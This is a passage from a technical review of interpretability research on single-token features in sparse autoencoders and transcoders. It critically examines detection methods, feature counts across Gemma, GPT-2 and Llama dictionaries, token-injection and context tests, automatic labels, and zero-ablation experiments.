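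The count of 364 also depends on the copy of the data used. Cho and colleagues exported the top activations from Neuronpedia a second time and repeated the test with shorter lists. They found 219 features with the top 5 tokens, 171 with the top 7 and 164 with the top 10. If the trend continued, a top-20 list from the second export would give 164 or fewer, less than half the published count. They acknowledge that the two exports are not on a common scale.

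### Comparing decoder vectors with token vectors

The weights offer a test that needs no text. An SAE on the residual stream has to rebuild activations that include the current token's embedding, so a single-token feature's decoder vector should point in roughly the same direction as that embedding. Cosine similarity measures how closely they agree:

$$\cos(w_i, E_t) = \frac{w_i \cdot E_t}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert E_t \rVert}$$

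Here $w_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ and $E_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. Cho and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.67 for single-token features. Other features average 0.39, which is high enough that similarity alone doesn't identify a single-token feature.

The comparison with the unembedding, usually called the logit lens, gives the expected token for 89% of single-token features. It treats the feature as if it wrote directly to the output, with no later layer intervening. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so comparing a decoder vector with one is nearly the same measurement as comparing it with the other. A vector that points towards the embedding of "red" will usually have "red" as its top output token too. This weakens the argument of Cho and colleagues, who treat the two results as evidence that single-token features connect the input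 side of the model to the output side. In a model with separate matrices, such as Llama-3.1-8B, the embedding comparison is the one relevant to the input token.

Cho and colleagues also built a detector from the embedding comparison, mainly for the experiments in which they remove features. It works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and every token embedding, and keep the 20 highest.
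2. Calculate the gap ratio from the top two similarities.
3. Select the feature if its gap ratio is above the 99th percentile for its layer and its highest similarity is above 0.2.
4. Discard it if the top token is whitespace or a special token.

The detector does not use lexical purity to select features. On LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, it selected 2,872 features, and each activated on its supposed token at least once in about 524,000 tokens of text. This check on the weights is useful but weak, because a feature could pass it and still activate mostly on other tokens.

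The gap ratio can also cause problems here. If " red" and " Red" have similar embeddings, a decoder vector pointing between them will have high similarity to both, so the gap will be small. The detector is therefore more likely to find features for tokens with no close variants in the vocabulary.

### The geometry of single-token features

In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, single-token features also have decoder vectors that are more similar to each other than those of other features, with an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.103 compared with 0.022. The claim that they cluster 4.7 times more tightly comes from this ratio. A similarity of 0.103 still corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, so the vectors are close to perpendicular. Token embeddings may share a component that decoder vectors inherit when they copy them, which would produce some similarity even between unrelated words.

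Cho and colleagues also estimate the intrinsic dimension of each group, meaning how many directions the vectors effectively vary in. They base the estimate on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a vector. In layer 0, it is 60.4 for single-token features and 118.4 for the rest. However, this estimator tends to give lower values for small samples in high-dimensional spaces, and that layer has only 331 single-token features against more than 24,000 others. The paper also reports an estimate of 31.4 for single-token features in the final layer, where the activation test found none, so that figure must come from a different selection.

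The comparison between layers is more useful for someone reading a circuit. For each pair of adjacent layers, Cho and colleagues took the 50 main directions of variation among the decoder vectors and measured how well the two sets aligned, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The alignment between layers 0 and 1 was 0.26 in GPT-2 Small and 0.23 in Gemma-2-2B. Between later layers, it stayed above 0.9 in GPT-2 Small and ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B. About 87% of GPT-2 Small's layer 0 features had no close match in layer 1.

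Single-token features persisted through this change better than others. Their similarity to the closest feature in the next layer was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for other features. For example, features for "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott" appeared at both layers 5 and 6. In a circuit built from residual-stream SAEs, features for the same word at successive layers may therefore be the same signal, captured by each layer's SAE, with no new processing in between.

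### De-embedding a transcoder feature

The decoder comparison doesn't carry over to transcoders. A transcoder's decoder vector is part of an MLP layer's output, which need not resemble the token that caused it, so the encoder vector is the one to examine. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply it by the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary and call the result a de-embedding:

$$d_i = W_E^{\top} f_{\text{enc},i}$$

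Each column of $W_E$ is one token's embedding, and $f_{\text{enc},i}$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$. Each entry of $d_i$ measures how much a token's embedding contributes directly to the feature. For a single-token feature, the tokens with the highest entries should be variants of one word. For one feature in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames, mostly Polish, so this feature responds to a family of tokens.

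De-embeddings work well in the first layer. In a series of blind case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what features in a later layer responded to without looking at any text. In one study, two layer 0 features contributed strongly to the later feature, and their de-embeddings showed variants of the semicolon. The later feature turned out to activate on semicolons in academic citations. Layer 0 features tended to be single-token features, and knowing which ones were active revealed so much of the prompt that Dunefsky and colleagues ruled out using this information in six of the studies to make them harder.

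A de-embedding is less reliable for features in later layers because it covers only the direct path from the embedding to the feature. A feature may instead respond to an earlier MLP layer's output for the token, and its de-embedding would not show this.

### WeightLens

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to deeper layers with a method called WeightLens, which labels transcoder features with the tokens that activate them. It needs neither a dataset nor a language model to write the labels. It starts at the first layer and works upwards in three steps.

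1. It computes the de-embedding of each feature and keeps the tokens whose scores stand out. The score's distance from the average must be at least 4 standard deviations in GPT-2 Small, and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
2. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the decoder vectors of all features in earlier layers. Where a connection is more than 3 standard deviations from the average, the feature inherits the earlier feature's tokens as candidates.
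3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps only those that activate the feature.

The third step is essential because the thresholds let through a lot of noise. If the de-embedding scores were random and normally distributed, about 1.6 of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary would still score more than 4 standard deviations above the mean for each feature. For the connections, a threshold of 3 standard deviations would let through about 22 features by chance from each earlier layer with 16,384 features.

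A Gemma-2-2B feature at layer 20 shows why the method looks at earlier features. It responds to variants of "all", but the tokens with the highest de-embedding scores are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. A layer 18 feature connects strongly to it, and that feature's de-embedding correctly gives "All", "all" and "ALL". The method uses these tokens as candidates for the layer 20 feature, which a test based on its own de-embedding alone would have missed.

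The third step can also reject tokens that belong in the label. For example, one layer 3 feature activates on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib and on the token "receptor". A layer 2 feature for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but neither word alone activates the layer 3 feature. WeightLens keeps "receptor" and omits the plotting code, so the label makes a feature with two uses look like a single-token feature.

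WeightLens found valid labels for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The share falls in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama and partly recovers in later layers. At layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, many labelled features respond to a clear input token and promote a different, clear output token that is likely to follow it. For example, one feature responds to "apologize" and promotes "for".

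Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the labels with Neuronpedia's explanations and with those from a method called MaxAct*, both of which language models had written from a feature's strongest activations. They evaluated about 250 features per layer with a language model as judge. Clarity measures whether the judge can use the label to write text that activates the feature. Responsiveness measures whether natural text that fits the label activates the feature more strongly than other text. Purity, which is unrelated to lexical purity, measures whether the feature activates only on text that fits the label. The table shows averages over the ten layers of Gemma-2-2B for which the paper gives scores.

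| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Clarity is high because the tokens in a WeightLens label do activate the feature, but purity is low (only 0.29 at layer 10) because other inputs often activate it too. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that many of these features also depend on context, which running the model on single tokens can't detect.

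WeightLens is therefore a good way to shortlist single-token features. A feature with one validated word is a candidate, but it may also activate on other words or miss some occurrences of that word. The 58.8% for GPT-2 Small isn't comparable with the 0.12% from the activation test, both for this reason and because one figure is for transcoders and the other for SAEs.

### How common they are

Of the 364 single-token features in GPT-2 Small, 331 are in layer 0, 17 are in layer 1, and 16 are in the other ten layers. Cho and colleagues take this as support for the idea that layer 0 encodes token identity before attention moves information between positions.

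The concentration reflects where the dictionary reads from more than it reflects the model. According to Neuronpedia, the layer 0 dictionary reads the residual stream at the start of the first layer, before any attention. The stream there contains only the embeddings of the token and its position, so none of the dictionary's 24,576 features can depend on context. The layer 1 dictionary is the first whose features could depend on context. The decoder vectors also change sharply between these two dictionaries.

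For the other models, the two detectors give very different totals. GemmaScope is a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The counts of 77, 23 and 1 in the table below are calculated from published percentages, whose denominator is again the number of features in a single layer.

| SAEs | Activation test | Share of all features | Decoder test | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
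| GPT-2 Small, RES-JB | 364 | 0.12% | no full count | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 77 | 0.018% | 2,626 | 0.62% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 23 | 0.003% | 3,759 | 0.55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 1 | 0.0001% | 2,872 | 0.27% |

The two bottom rows are the source of the most striking figure in the paper, that single-token features are 46 times as common in GemmaScope as in LlamaScope. The ratio follows exactly from 23 features in one set and 1 in the other:

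$$\frac{23 / 16{,}384}{1 / 32{,}768} = 46$$

Even the single LlamaScope feature is doubtful, because Cho and colleagues report gap ratios of at most 0.17 for LlamaScope, below the threshold of 0.3. The 46-fold difference shrinks to twofold with the decoder test.

An earlier abstract from the same project, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, gives the 46-fold ratio for layer 0 alone. This can't be right for Gemma-2-9B. The activation test found only one or two single-token features in its layer 0 (0.01%), and a share 46 times smaller would be less than one feature in LlamaScope. The decoder test reverses the order in layer 0, where LlamaScope has 280 single-token features out of 32,768 (0.85%) and GemmaScope has 76 out of 16,384 (0.46%).

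Cho and colleagues think the tests probably differ because LlamaScope was trained with a TopK activation function and then converted to JumpReLU, which changed the distribution of activation values and therefore the gap ratios. They treat the 46-fold figure as a rough bound and draw their conclusions from comparisons within a single model. The figure mainly shows that one should not apply a gap threshold chosen for one family of SAEs to another without checking the distribution first.

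The evidence for a decline with model size has a similar weakness. The published shares fall from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. The reported fall is steeper in layer 0, from 1.35% to 0.50% to 0.01%. But 0.50% of a layer in Gemma-2-2B is 82 features, more than the 77 that the activation test found in all 26 layers together. That number matches the decoder test's count for layer 0, so the layer 0 figures seem to mix the two detectors. When the decoder test is used for both Gemma models, the share across all layers falls only from 0.62% to 0.55%.

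The decoder test selects only features above the 99th percentile of their layer, so it can never find more than about 1% of features, however many are single-token. In a layer of 16,384 features, the maximum is 164. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, six of the eight SAE designs fall between 0.92% and 0.99%. This is weak evidence that design makes little difference, because the percentile rule would produce nearly the same result from very different dictionaries. The other two designs are clearly below the limit, Gated at 0.38% and P-Anneal at 0.42%, so design may matter.

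The same limit affects the comparison of layers. Cho and colleagues contrast GPT-2 Small, where nearly all the single-token features are in layer 0, with Gemma-2-2B, where no layer has more than about 6% of them. But the GPT-2 Small counts come from the activation test, while the Gemma counts come from the decoder test, which caps each layer's count at 164 and so understates the differences between layers. Layers 1 to 3 of Gemma have 149 to 157 features each, close to the cap, so their true counts could be much higher.

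Counts well below the maximum are more informative, because the minimum similarity of 0.2 must have excluded most candidates in those layers. In LlamaScope, layer 1 reaches its maximum of 328, but layer 10 has only 28 single-token features and the last layer has 1. About 60% of the single-token features are in the first six of the 32 layers. This is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-2 Small and Gemma that single-token features occur mainly in a model's early layers.

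Wider dictionaries have more single-token features. In published activation-test results for GPT-2 Small, the share of single-token features is 0.8% when the dictionary has four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and 1.48% when it has 32 times as many. Because the larger dictionary also has eight times as many features, the number of single-token features grows about fifteenfold, from roughly 25 to 364. The decoder test can't measure the effect of width, because the maximum number of features it can count grows in proportion to the dictionary's size. For example, by this test a GemmaScope dictionary with 65,000 features had 654 single-token features, almost exactly 1%.

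The finding that single-token features favour moderately frequent tokens also comes from about 330 features in GPT-2 Small's layer 0. Single-token features are less likely than other features to correspond to very frequent or rare tokens. The 1,000 most frequent tokens account for 5.7% of single-token features and 20.4% of other features, while tokens outside the 10,000 most frequent account for 27.8% and 52.9% respectively.

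The test itself could have produced part of this pattern. Only the single-token features had to pass the complete-word rule, so the comparison group includes features for word fragments, and a difference in frequency between fragments and whole words would look like an effect of single-token features. Common words also often have several variants, with and without capitals and spaces, and a feature that responds equally to all of them fails the gap test. Merging the variants before calculating the gap, and comparing only features for complete words, would show how much of the pattern remains.

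## Checking that the token, not the context, drives the feature

A feature's strongest activations show which tokens it activates on, but not whether the text before the token matters. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a layer 18 feature of Gemma-2-2B that looks like a single-token feature, because its 45 examples on Neuronpedia were mostly "the", but "the" alone does not activate it. When they ran the model on each token in its vocabulary by itself, 22 other tokens activated the feature. The strongest were "InThe" and "inthe", followed by Italian words such as "Nella" ("in the"). The feature probably responds to the meaning "in the", which English usually spreads over two tokens, so "the" activates it only after a word like "in".

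Let $f(c, t)$ be a feature's activation on token $t$ after context $c$. For an ideal single-token feature, $f$ depends only on $t$. We can check this by changing the context while keeping the token, changing the token while keeping the context, or cutting the context down to its last few tokens.

| Kind of feature | Same token, unrelated text | Same context, different token | Shortest text that restores the activation |
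|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token | Active at similar strength | Silent, except on variants | The token alone |
| Token-in-context | Silent in most texts | Silent | The token and some earlier text |
| Neither: responds to a family of tokens | Active | Active on related tokens | The token alone |
| Neither: responds to the context | Silent in most texts | Active on many tokens | Usually several tokens |

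No single column is enough to identify a single-token feature. A feature for a family of tokens gives the same results as a single-token feature in the first and third tests, and only swapping the token distinguishes them. Output-token features usually belong in the bottom row, because many different words can precede the same next token.

### Token injection: same token, different context

1. Collect natural texts on varied subjects that contain the token, and record the feature's activation at the token's position.
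2. Insert the token into texts that lack it, with the same capitals and leading space.
3. Insert random tokens of similar frequency into the same texts as a control.
4. Compare the activations with the feature's usual strength on that token.

A single-token feature should be active in nearly all of these texts, and a token-in-context feature only in certain kinds of text. There is no agreed threshold for counting a feature as active. Half its usual strength is a reasonable choice, but reporting the full range of values is more informative.

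The check that takes the least compute is to run the model on the token alone, after the beginning-of-text marker. Scanning Gemma-2-2B's whole vocabulary this way takes about 512,000 token positions, compared with 4.7 million for the texts behind Neuronpedia's examples, and one scan covers every feature. Liu and colleagues also place tokens in short templates, such as "The" followed by the token. One layer 6 feature responded to "endforeach", a PHP keyword, with activations between 23.4 and 32.5 across six templates, although Neuronpedia's examples for that feature don't include the word. A single-token feature should be this stable, but such short templates vary the context very little.

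The main risk of putting a token in unrelated text is that the result is unnatural. A model may process "red" differently in the middle of a sentence about tax law. If the feature doesn't activate there, that is weaker evidence that it needs context than if it doesn't activate in a natural sentence. Where we measure also matters, because if we take the highest activation anywhere in the text, we may credit the token with an activation on the next word.

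### Token swapping: same context, different token

1. Take texts in which the feature is active on the token and cut them off after it, since later text can't affect the activation.
2. Replace the token with its variants, with related words, and with other tokens that the model considers likely at that point.
3. Record the activation at the same position.

If only variants of the token activate the feature, the token is necessary, but the context may be necessary too. If related words also activate it, the feature responds to a family of tokens or to a concept. If almost any token activates it, the context drives the feature.

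The choice of replacement tokens matters a lot. Liu and colleagues found another layer 18 feature that no token activated by itself. When they put "Despite" before each token, 39 of the 255,994 tokens activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature seems to activate when "Despite" is followed by something good. Fifty random replacements for "flawless" would almost certainly have missed the other 38 tokens, making the feature look like a token-in-context feature for "flawless".

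Replacements should be single tokens, so that positions don't shift. If the token occurs earlier in the text, we should replace it there too, because attention can carry information forward from the earlier occurrence. In a TopK dictionary, a feature can also drop to zero because the new token activates other features more strongly. We can check for this by looking at the feature's value before the TopK step.

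### Context shortening: the last *n* tokens

1. Choose positions where the feature is strongly active.
2. Keep only the last $n$ tokens up to and including that position, after the beginning-of-text marker, for $n = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on.
3. Find the smallest $n$ that restores most of the original activation, and repeat for many positions.

A single-token feature should need only $n = 1$ at almost every position. If $n$ is larger, the context matters, and swapping the token shows whether the token also matters. *Tokenized SAEs* describes a broader version of this test that uses 212,000 of the most common sequences of up to six tokens. A minority of layer 8 features in GPT-2 Small did not activate on any of them, so those features need longer contexts or rarer phrases.

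Shortening a text also moves the token to an earlier position, which can change the activation for reasons unrelated to meaning. Replacing the earlier text with unrelated text of the same length avoids this. The activation may fall again as $n$ grows if earlier text suppresses the feature, so it's best to check longer contexts even when $n = 1$ is enough.

### Token injection applied to "reasoning features"

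The largest test of this kind is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026, published at ICML). It examines whether features that researchers believed to represent reasoning respond only to words common in reasoning text, such as "wait" or "let".

They first explain why an SAE might prefer the words. Suppose an activation is $h = a v_1 + b g$, where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue like "wait", and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over $k - 1$ other directions. With a sparsity penalty of weight $\lambda$, the SAE recovers the cue with strength $a - \lambda/2$ (or zero if this is negative). The expected squared length of what it recovers from the rest is at most

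$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, with $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and 400 other directions, the SAE keeps 81% of the cue's squared length and at most about 5% of the rest. However, the argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own, and it shows only how an SAE could miss reasoning.

To find candidate features, Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 pieces of reasoning text with 1,000 pieces of general web text, each 64 tokens long. The reasoning text came from one of two sets of worked answers, s1K (difficult mathematics problems) or General Inquiry (many subjects). For each feature, they took the highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the 100 features with the highest $d$. Earlier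 studies chose their reasoning features in a similar way, but this method can also select features that respond to a topic, especially with s1K, since most web text isn't about mathematics.

They then compared 500 unmodified web texts with 500 in which they had inserted tokens that strongly activated the candidate on reasoning text. They tried eight ways of doing this. Four of them used three of the feature's top ten tokens, for example at the start of the text or in place of random words. The others inserted short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. The best result of the eight determined the feature's class:

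- token-driven, if $d$ was at least 0.8;
- partially token-driven, from 0.5 to 0.8;
- weakly token-driven, from 0.2 to 0.5;
- context-dependent, below 0.2 or not statistically significant.

The main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. They used two Gemma-3 models and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The table shows results for these models and three others, which were each tested at one layer on both datasets.

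| Model | Token-driven | Partially | Weakly | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main configurations, average | 44% | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Main configurations, range | 23–66% | 6–16% | 14–25% | 10–55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37% | 17–18% | 24–28% | 17–33% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6–8% | 4–9% | 29–33% | 54–57% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1–2% | 7–18% | 35–36% | 44–57% |

The paper's headline result is that 45–90% of candidates respond to injection across 22 configurations, but this range comes from only the main 14. The response rate falls as low as 43% in the other models, and two runs that ranked the candidates differently reached 95% and 96%. Strong effects are also much rarer in the Gemma-2 models, where most responding features respond only weakly.

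"Token-driven" is a much looser category than "single-token". Suppose that a feature is silent in all the unmodified texts and that injection activates it, always at the same strength, in a fraction $r$ of the others. Then

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1-r}}$$

which reaches 0.8 when $r$ is only 0.24, and 0.2 when $r$ is 0.02. A feature that needs the right context in three texts out of four can therefore count as token-driven, although the table of outcomes above would make it a token-in-context feature. It can also respond to several different tokens, or to a phrase. The opposite error is possible too: if a token already occurs in more than 98% of the unmodified texts, even a perfect single-token feature for it would count as context-dependent, because injection can hardly raise its highest activation.

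The comparison with unmodified text also doesn't show whether inserting any three tokens would have had some effect. A control with random tokens would settle this. Chance is a smaller concern, since with 500 texts in each group it would rarely produce a $d$ of 0.2, even when taking the best of eight attempts.

For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 with s1K, injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text, which Ma and colleagues call parity. But the median rose only from 26 for unmodified text to 69 after injection, less than half the 144 for reasoning text.

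They also computed a concentration score, the share of each candidate's total activation that fell on its 30 strongest tokens. Depending on the configuration, between 30% and 78% of candidates scored above 0.5. This is another loose test, since a feature spread evenly over 30 tokens would score 1. Its results also don't agree well with the injection results. For all seven combinations of model and layer, more features scored above 0.5 with General Inquiry than with s1K, but for five of the seven, fewer features responded to injection. A feature can activate on only a few tokens and still need a particular context to activate.

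#### Features that passed the injection test

Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration, 248 in total. The language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning, meant to activate the feature to more than half its maximum, and paraphrases of reasoning text, meant to keep it below 5% of its maximum. Gemini could revise its hypothesis and try again up to ten times. It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. It also classified none of another 117 features, from the three further models, as genuine.

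For example, one Gemma-3-4B feature was active on a passage that works out how many stickers Jane has left after giving some away. It was also strongly active on a sentence about stocking a break room "effectively" and "comprehensively", but barely active on a paraphrase of the sticker problem. Gemini's explanation was that the feature detects adverbs like these together with "I" and "first". So a feature that passes an injection test may still be responding to a combination of words that the test didn't insert, rather than representing something abstract.

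The verdicts are less independent than they look, because the same model proposed the explanation, wrote the counterexamples and judged the result. A few counterexamples also can't show how often a feature is wrong in ordinary text. One could also argue that the sticker feature may detect a real difference between the two passages, since the original works out an answer while the paraphrase only reports how to get one.

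In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified three of the top candidate features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks never rose, and in one case it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. They don't consider this good evidence either way, since a feature can affect a model's answers without representing reasoning.

They conclude that researchers need more than a difference in activation between reasoning and other text to call something a reasoning feature, and should treat such a difference as a hypothesis to test. They don't claim that SAEs contain no information about reasoning, which could be spread over many features or mixed with responses to particular words. This conclusion seems right, because the injection results alone show that the contrast isn't enough to identify reasoning features, even if many of the "token-driven" features also depend on context.

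### When the label hides the token

Automatic labels can make a single-token feature look like a concept feature. Cho and colleagues identified a layer 3 feature of Gemma-2-2B as a single-token feature for "operatorname", a LaTeX typesetting command for printing function names. Neuronpedia labels it "terms related to mathematical operators and functions". The feature's decoder vector gives "operatorname" a logit of 3.30 and the next-highest token only 0.83. In another SAE for the same layer, the corresponding feature is labeled "the string operatorname". Two features for "mathbf", the LaTeX command for bold type, are labeled "mathematical terminologies" and "linear algebra expressions".

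Such a label changes how we interpret a circuit. Suppose an attribution graph has an arrow from the "operatorname" feature to a later feature that promotes "sin". Under the published label, the model seems to recognise that the text is about functions and then name one. If the feature responds only to "operatorname", the arrow shows only that the model has learned what tends to follow a LaTeX command. The feature would then be inactive on the same question in plain English, and the explanation would not apply. Cho and colleagues found the feature from its decoder vector, so we still need to test when it activates. We could do this by inserting "operatorname" into a recipe, and by replacing it with "log" or "derivative" in a mathematical text.

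The opposite mistake is to treat a feature as a token detector because its label names a token. Cho and colleagues list a layer 22 feature of Gemma-2-2B as a single-token feature for "al", but its first label on Neuronpedia is about the word "et". According to Liu and colleagues, this type of label uses only activation examples, so the feature probably activates on "et" and the listing is probably wrong. Two other labels, which also use the logits, are "Followed by 'al'" and "et al", and the token with the highest logit is " al". Neuronpedia gives the same three kinds of description for a layer 18 feature.

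The feature therefore seems to activate on "et" and predict "al". The decoder test can't distinguish activating on a token from predicting it, because Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Injection can show what activates the feature. If the feature is active on "et" in French text, where it means "and", it may be a single-token feature for "et". If it is active only in citations, it is a token-in-context feature. Only activation on "al" would support the original classification.

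Someone reading a circuit might delete the feature labeled "the word et" because the label suggests it only restates the input. That would remove a step that promotes the model's answer.

This mismatch between input and output seems to be common. Liu and colleagues wrote separate descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes for 250 features of Gemma-2-2B. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 features, and in 70.7% of those cases the two differed in meaning. One layer 0 feature, which Neuronpedia labels "Isolation and individualism", responds to the word "alone" and promotes words like "horrible" and "cruel". The percentage is approximate, because a language model helped classify the pairs, and two researchers who classified a sample of 40 agreed on only 70% of them.

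To test a feature's label, Liu and colleagues have a language model write texts that should activate the feature if the label is correct, and closely related texts that should not. The label passes if the feature responds as expected to at least 80% of the texts in each group. For the label "mathematical operators and functions", the first group should include formulas without the "operatorname" command. If the feature does not activate on those formulas, the label is too broad.

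## Testing what a single-token feature does by removing it

Knowing which token activates a feature doesn't tell us whether the model uses the feature. The standard test is zero-ablation, which means removing the feature's contribution wherever it is active, rerunning the rest of the model and seeing what changes. Cho and colleagues removed more than 20,000 single-token features this way and found that the model's score for the feature's token usually fell. But most of the falls were tiny, and they don't show whether later steps depend on the feature, which is what matters for a circuit.

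### How zero-ablation works

For an SAE on the residual stream, the procedure has four steps.

1. Find positions where the feature's activation $f_i$ is above zero, either in ordinary text or in prompts for the task that the circuit explains.
2. Subtract the feature's contribution from the model's activation $x$ at each position. If $w_i$ is the feature's decoder vector, the new activation is $x' = x - f_i\,w_i$.
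3. Run the remaining layers on $x'$ and record how much a chosen logit changes.
4. Repeat with control features that are active at the same positions and have contributions of similar length, since removing any large vector disturbs the model.

Step 2 starts from the real activation, so whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in place. For a transcoder, we instead subtract the feature's contribution from the MLP layer's output. If the transcoder is cross-layer, we subtract the feature's contribution from every output it writes to. The open-source package circuit-tracer (listed as *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*) can set transcoder features to any value and show how the model's output changes.

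We can calculate part of the result without rerunning the model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give the direct effect of a component on a token's logit as its activation times the dot product of its write vector and the token's unembedding vector, before the final normalisation. If the normalisation divides by $\sigma$, removing feature $i$ directly changes the logit of token $t$ by

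$$\Delta z_t = -\frac{f_i\,(w_i \cdot u_t)}{\sigma}$$

where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. As an invented example in three dimensions, suppose a feature for "red" has an activation of 8 and the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the unembedding vector of "red" is (0.5, 0.25, 1.2). The dot product is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the feature contributes 8 × 0.5 = 4 before normalisation. With $\sigma = 10$, removing it lowers the logit of "red" by 0.4. If the unembedding vector of "wine" is (0.1, 0.05, 0.9), its logit falls by only 0.08.

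The measured change can differ from the direct effect because the altered activation also affects later layers and the final normalisation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that, on tokens where an attention head's direct effect was strong, the normalisation alone offset around 30% of it on average. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes later attention layers that compensate when an earlier one is removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components always oppose the earlier signal in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on in response to damage, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. In four language models, 68 of the 81 later directions they tested varied with the signal in this way, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. They studied neurons and similar directions, not SAE features, but in either case a small net change could hide a large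 direct effect. It therefore helps to report both the net change and the direct effect, and to test several activation values as well as zero.

Zero is also a debatable replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model component, and lists alternatives such as the component's mean value or its value on another prompt. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), these two alternatives remove only the information that varies across the chosen prompts.

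Zero is a less arbitrary replacement value for a sparse feature, because the feature is inactive on nearly all text. If it activates at 8 on one token in 10,000, its mean is 0.0008, so replacing its activation with the mean is almost the same as setting it to zero. But it is still unnatural for the model to process a prompt containing "red" while the "red" feature is inactive. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that nearly any intervention on an internal component has this problem.

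### Removing single-token features layer by layer

Cho and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and SAE family at every layer with an SAE, 208 layers in all. They used 4,096 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText and left out features active at fewer than five positions. For each feature, they measured the logit of its own token at the positions where the feature was active. As controls, they used three or five random features per single-token feature, chosen from the same SAE and with a mean activation within a factor of two of that feature's.

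In 178 of the 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls, after correction for multiple tests. The table shows the results for each combination. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the number of active features per batch instead of per token. The fourth column counts the layers where removal significantly changed the token's logit-lens score in at least one later layer. The last column, recovery, gives the share of features whose token kept roughly the same rank.

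| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant fall | Layers affecting a later layer | Median logit change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
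| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

Most of the median effects are a few thousandths of a logit. A fall of 0.003 lowers the token's odds by 0.3%, while the median fall in Llama-3.1-8B lowers them by 31%. The averages are higher than the medians because a minority of features have large effects. Across all models, removing the feature changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number features, 38% of function-word features and 13% of content-noun features.

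The controls may have been too weak a comparison. Cho and colleagues measured their effects at positions where the single-token feature was active, but a random sparse feature is usually inactive there, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. In two of the seven combinations, the controls' median effect was zero when rounded to five decimal places. If most controls were inactive, the comparison mainly shows that removing an active feature has more effect than removing an inactive one. The paper doesn't report how many controls were active at those positions, which is the number needed to check this.

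#### Early and late layers

Cho and colleagues conclude that removing early features disrupts later layers, while removing late features changes the output directly. They measure disruption as the total change in the token's logit-lens readout over all later layers. Their conclusion is based on averages for the first and last quarter of the layers in four Gemma combinations.

| Model and SAEs | Logit change, early | Logit change, late | Disruption, early | Disruption, late |
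|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 64,000 | 4,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 29,000 | 4,000 |
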